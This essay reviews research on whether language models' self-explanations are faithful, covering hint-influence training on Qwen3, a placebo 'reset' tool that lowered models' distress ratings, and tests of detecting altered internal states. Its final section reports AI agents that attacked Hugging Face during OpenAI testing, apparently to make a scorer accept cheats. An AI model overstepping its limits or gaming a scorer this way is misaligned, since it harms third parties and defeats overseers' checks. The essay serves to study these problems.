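Researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 multiple-choice questions with hints. They recorded its answer to each question with and without the hint, which gave them the correct reply to "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They then trained the model to give these replies, using a penalty to keep its multiple-choice answers close to the original ones. The answers still drifted a little, so on some test questions the reply that was correct for the original model was wrong for the trained one.

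On those questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than its old behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgments of Reddit stories, which a model may judge more leniently when the user is the storyteller, and 63 per cent for requests that a model might accept or refuse depending on who the user claimed to be. A model that had only memorised its training data would have favoured the old explanations. A model trained without the penalty did favour them, and its answers had also changed more.

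The model could also explain behaviour it had only just learned. The researchers trained it to answer invented nonsense questions without showing it any explanations of the answers. It then correctly explained 90.5 per cent of those answers. A model that had never seen the nonsense questions could predict these explanations only at chance.

When the researchers mixed random errors into the training explanations, the effect appeared if at least 70 per cent of the explanations fitted the model's current behaviour, and collapsed at 60 per cent or below. Yet it survived when all the explanations came from another company's model, Llama, and matched Qwen's on only 53 per cent of the questions. The accuracy of the self-explanations fell in that case from 88 to 69 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a model learns nothing from random errors but can still learn from another model's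 explanations to look for the effect of a hint.

Guo and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations had a common source by copying internal states from one question into another and measuring how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

That is what one would expect if the explanation drew on the computation behind the answer, but a simpler process might produce the same result. Asked whether its answer would change without the hint, the model could work through the question again without it and compare the two answers. Its explanations would then keep up with changes in its behaviour, even though it was predicting its answer rather than observing how it had reached the original one. The prediction would probably be good, and that may be enough for someone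 who wants to know whether a hint made a difference.

The question also names the hint, which gives the models an advantage similar to the one Morris and colleagues gave their participants by asking about nine listed features. Each of Guo and colleagues' models learned about a single kind of cue, so the results don't show that a model would report an influence nobody had thought to ask about. The earlier models had failed to report such influences.

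### A reset button that did nothing

In a March 2026 experiment, models' self-reports changed with the wording of their situation. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task. They had to submit data, and the system rejected every submission, for a new reason each time. At each step, the model also had to rate how aversive its state was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

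Some runs included a tool that was falsely described as clearing the model's internal caches and returning it to a neutral state. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, 1.38 for Grok 4, 1.48 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 after the models used a tool that only checked the system's status. The models chose when to use either tool, so they may have done so when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway, but this should have affected the results for both tools.

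Changing the texts separately showed that most of the effect came from the tool's description rather than the message it returned. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, but Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude never used the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

Szeider's test assumes that a faithful report should stay the same when the wording changes but the task doesn't. But he also compares the tool to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain, and the tool's description may likewise have changed the model's internal state, which the model then reported correctly. If so, a report can fail the test and still be faithful, so Szeider goes too far in calling the test a necessary condition of faithfulness. His practical conclusion,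 that these ratings shouldn't be used to judge how the task is going, is safer, because the task was going just as badly after the reset.

The result shows what can happen when nobody has a correct answer to train a model on. Researchers can find out whether a hint changed a model's answer and train the model to say so, but they have no independent measurement of a model's "distress", if there is any, to compare with a rating of 5. The ratings don't explain anything the models did, and the result doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues.

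### Asking whether anything had changed

If a model's words can carry information about its internal states, we might expect it to notice when someone alters those states. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this on eight publicly downloadable models with up to about 15 billion weights. He altered a model's internal states while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked whether its computation had changed. He also asked this in sham runs, where he had altered nothing, to detect models that always say yes.

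One can score the answers by the chance that a model reports change more strongly on an altered run than on a sham run, with 0.5 meaning the model is guessing. The score was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs from only two models, each with about 7 billion weights. Across all eight models, Ferrara had 508 usable pairs, which also showed no overall ability to tell altered runs from sham ones, but that is too few pairs to conclude much about any one model.

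The models' internal states contained enough information to detect the changes. From those states, a simple statistical classifier could tell altered runs from sham runs 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in the other, where guessing would give 50. When it used states nearer the point where the model produces its answer, it made no errors on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained one model to report such changes, and it then answered correctly on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations that were not used in training. Before that training, the same model had given the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower on altered runs, which distinguished them from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

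Comparing the drop in confidence to a slip of the tongue would be misleading, even though Lanzer also behaved in ways that his account of himself left out. Nothing suggests that the model left the change out of its answer because of what the change was; it had never learned to connect the two.

Ferrara's question is also an odd way to learn a speaker's reasons, since a person may not know that a surgeon has touched her brain with an electrode and still know why she went home early. In an earlier study that Ferrara builds on, Jack Lindsey injected a concept into a larger model's internal states, and the model could sometimes detect that something was unusual and occasionally name the concept. Other researchers have since objected that such an injection can push a model towards answering yes, or that the model may be detecting only that something is abnormal. Ferrara's null result therefore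 applies to the smaller models tested, and it remains open whether larger models would give the same result.

### How the results fit together

Training explains much of the apparent conflict. Models that could report an influence had usually learned to do so, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments and Ferrara's trained model, while those that failed had mostly learned to produce text that people find plausible. Atkinson and colleagues' largest model is an exception, because practice at choosing was enough to make its reports accurate.

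The experiments all indicate that a model can contain information about itself that it doesn't report. Atkinson and colleagues think the information has to be in the right place in the model to be reported. Location can't be the full explanation, since Ferrara altered three models at six different depths, and their reports were no better at one depth than at another. Training may also need to give a model a reason to use the information.

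Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection, partly because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to how that process works. That was a reasonable assumption about an untrained model describing how it adds. It is hard to maintain as a general claim after the experiments in which explanations changed along with the models' behaviour. A speaker doesn't need separate access to the process if that process shapes both the answer and the explanation.

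Many researchers test a model's explanation by deleting the words the explanation mentions and seeing whether the answer changes, but this test can mislead. A model may still call a film review positive after every positive word is gone, because it can fall back on what it learned in training, so an accurate explanation may look false. Deleting words can also leave a sentence so strange that the model refuses to answer, which may make an irrelevant word look important.

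Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments that people can assess. A model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is sensible where the doctor can check the evidence, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on what produced it. But the argument doesn't show whether the model recommends a drug because of the patient's symptoms or because the manufacturer's name appears in the notes. A hospital that wants to know this needs to vary the notes and see whether the recommendation changes.

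### Whether a model has motives to avow

Investigators have already tried to determine the motives of a group of models. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the early view that they wanted to steal the solutions. A small team from the evaluation group METR then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says the primary motive seemed to be learning how to make the automatic scorer accept cheats. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported this finding without the qualification. The team drew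 on the agents' actions and on what they had written, including their chains of thought, but there was so much material that they needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help analyze it. They saw no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected them. Wijk told The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. METR had earlier asked for more than this in such cases, including the chance to rerun the models in similar situations and examine their training data. The motive METR named is therefore a hypothesis with decent support from what the agents did and weaker support from what they wrote.

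Most of the experiments don't depend on whether the models had motives. If deleting a hint changes an answer, the hint made a difference either way. Szeider uses "aversiveness" only for the numbers and words his models produced, and Ferrara makes claims about the flow of information, not about self-awareness. Some people will still object to the word "motive". On Davidson's account, an agent that acted for a reason would need something like a desire to fool the scorer and a belief about how to do it. The agents' persistence may convince some people that they had both, while others may say that training left them with a tendency to produce certain actions and that they didn't want anything.

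The dispute matters more to anyone who wants to treat a model's account of itself as final, because that position requires a sincere speaker and it is unclear what would make a model sincere. Some of the usual explanations of first-person authority also fit models better than others. Ferrara's trained model has something like Armstrong's inner scanner, because it learned to detect its own altered states. Re-answering a question without the hint resembles Evans's way of finding out what one believes. The comparison with a cry is harder to apply, because a model can learn to write "frustrated" from other people's sentences without ever having felt frustration.

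The model said it had used the school method to do the sum, although it hadn't carried anything. The school method was still its reason if, as Wittgenstein once suggested, a reason is just what a speaker gives when asked. But that reason would mislead an engineer trying to predict which sums the model would get wrong, because the engineer would look for mistakes in carrying.
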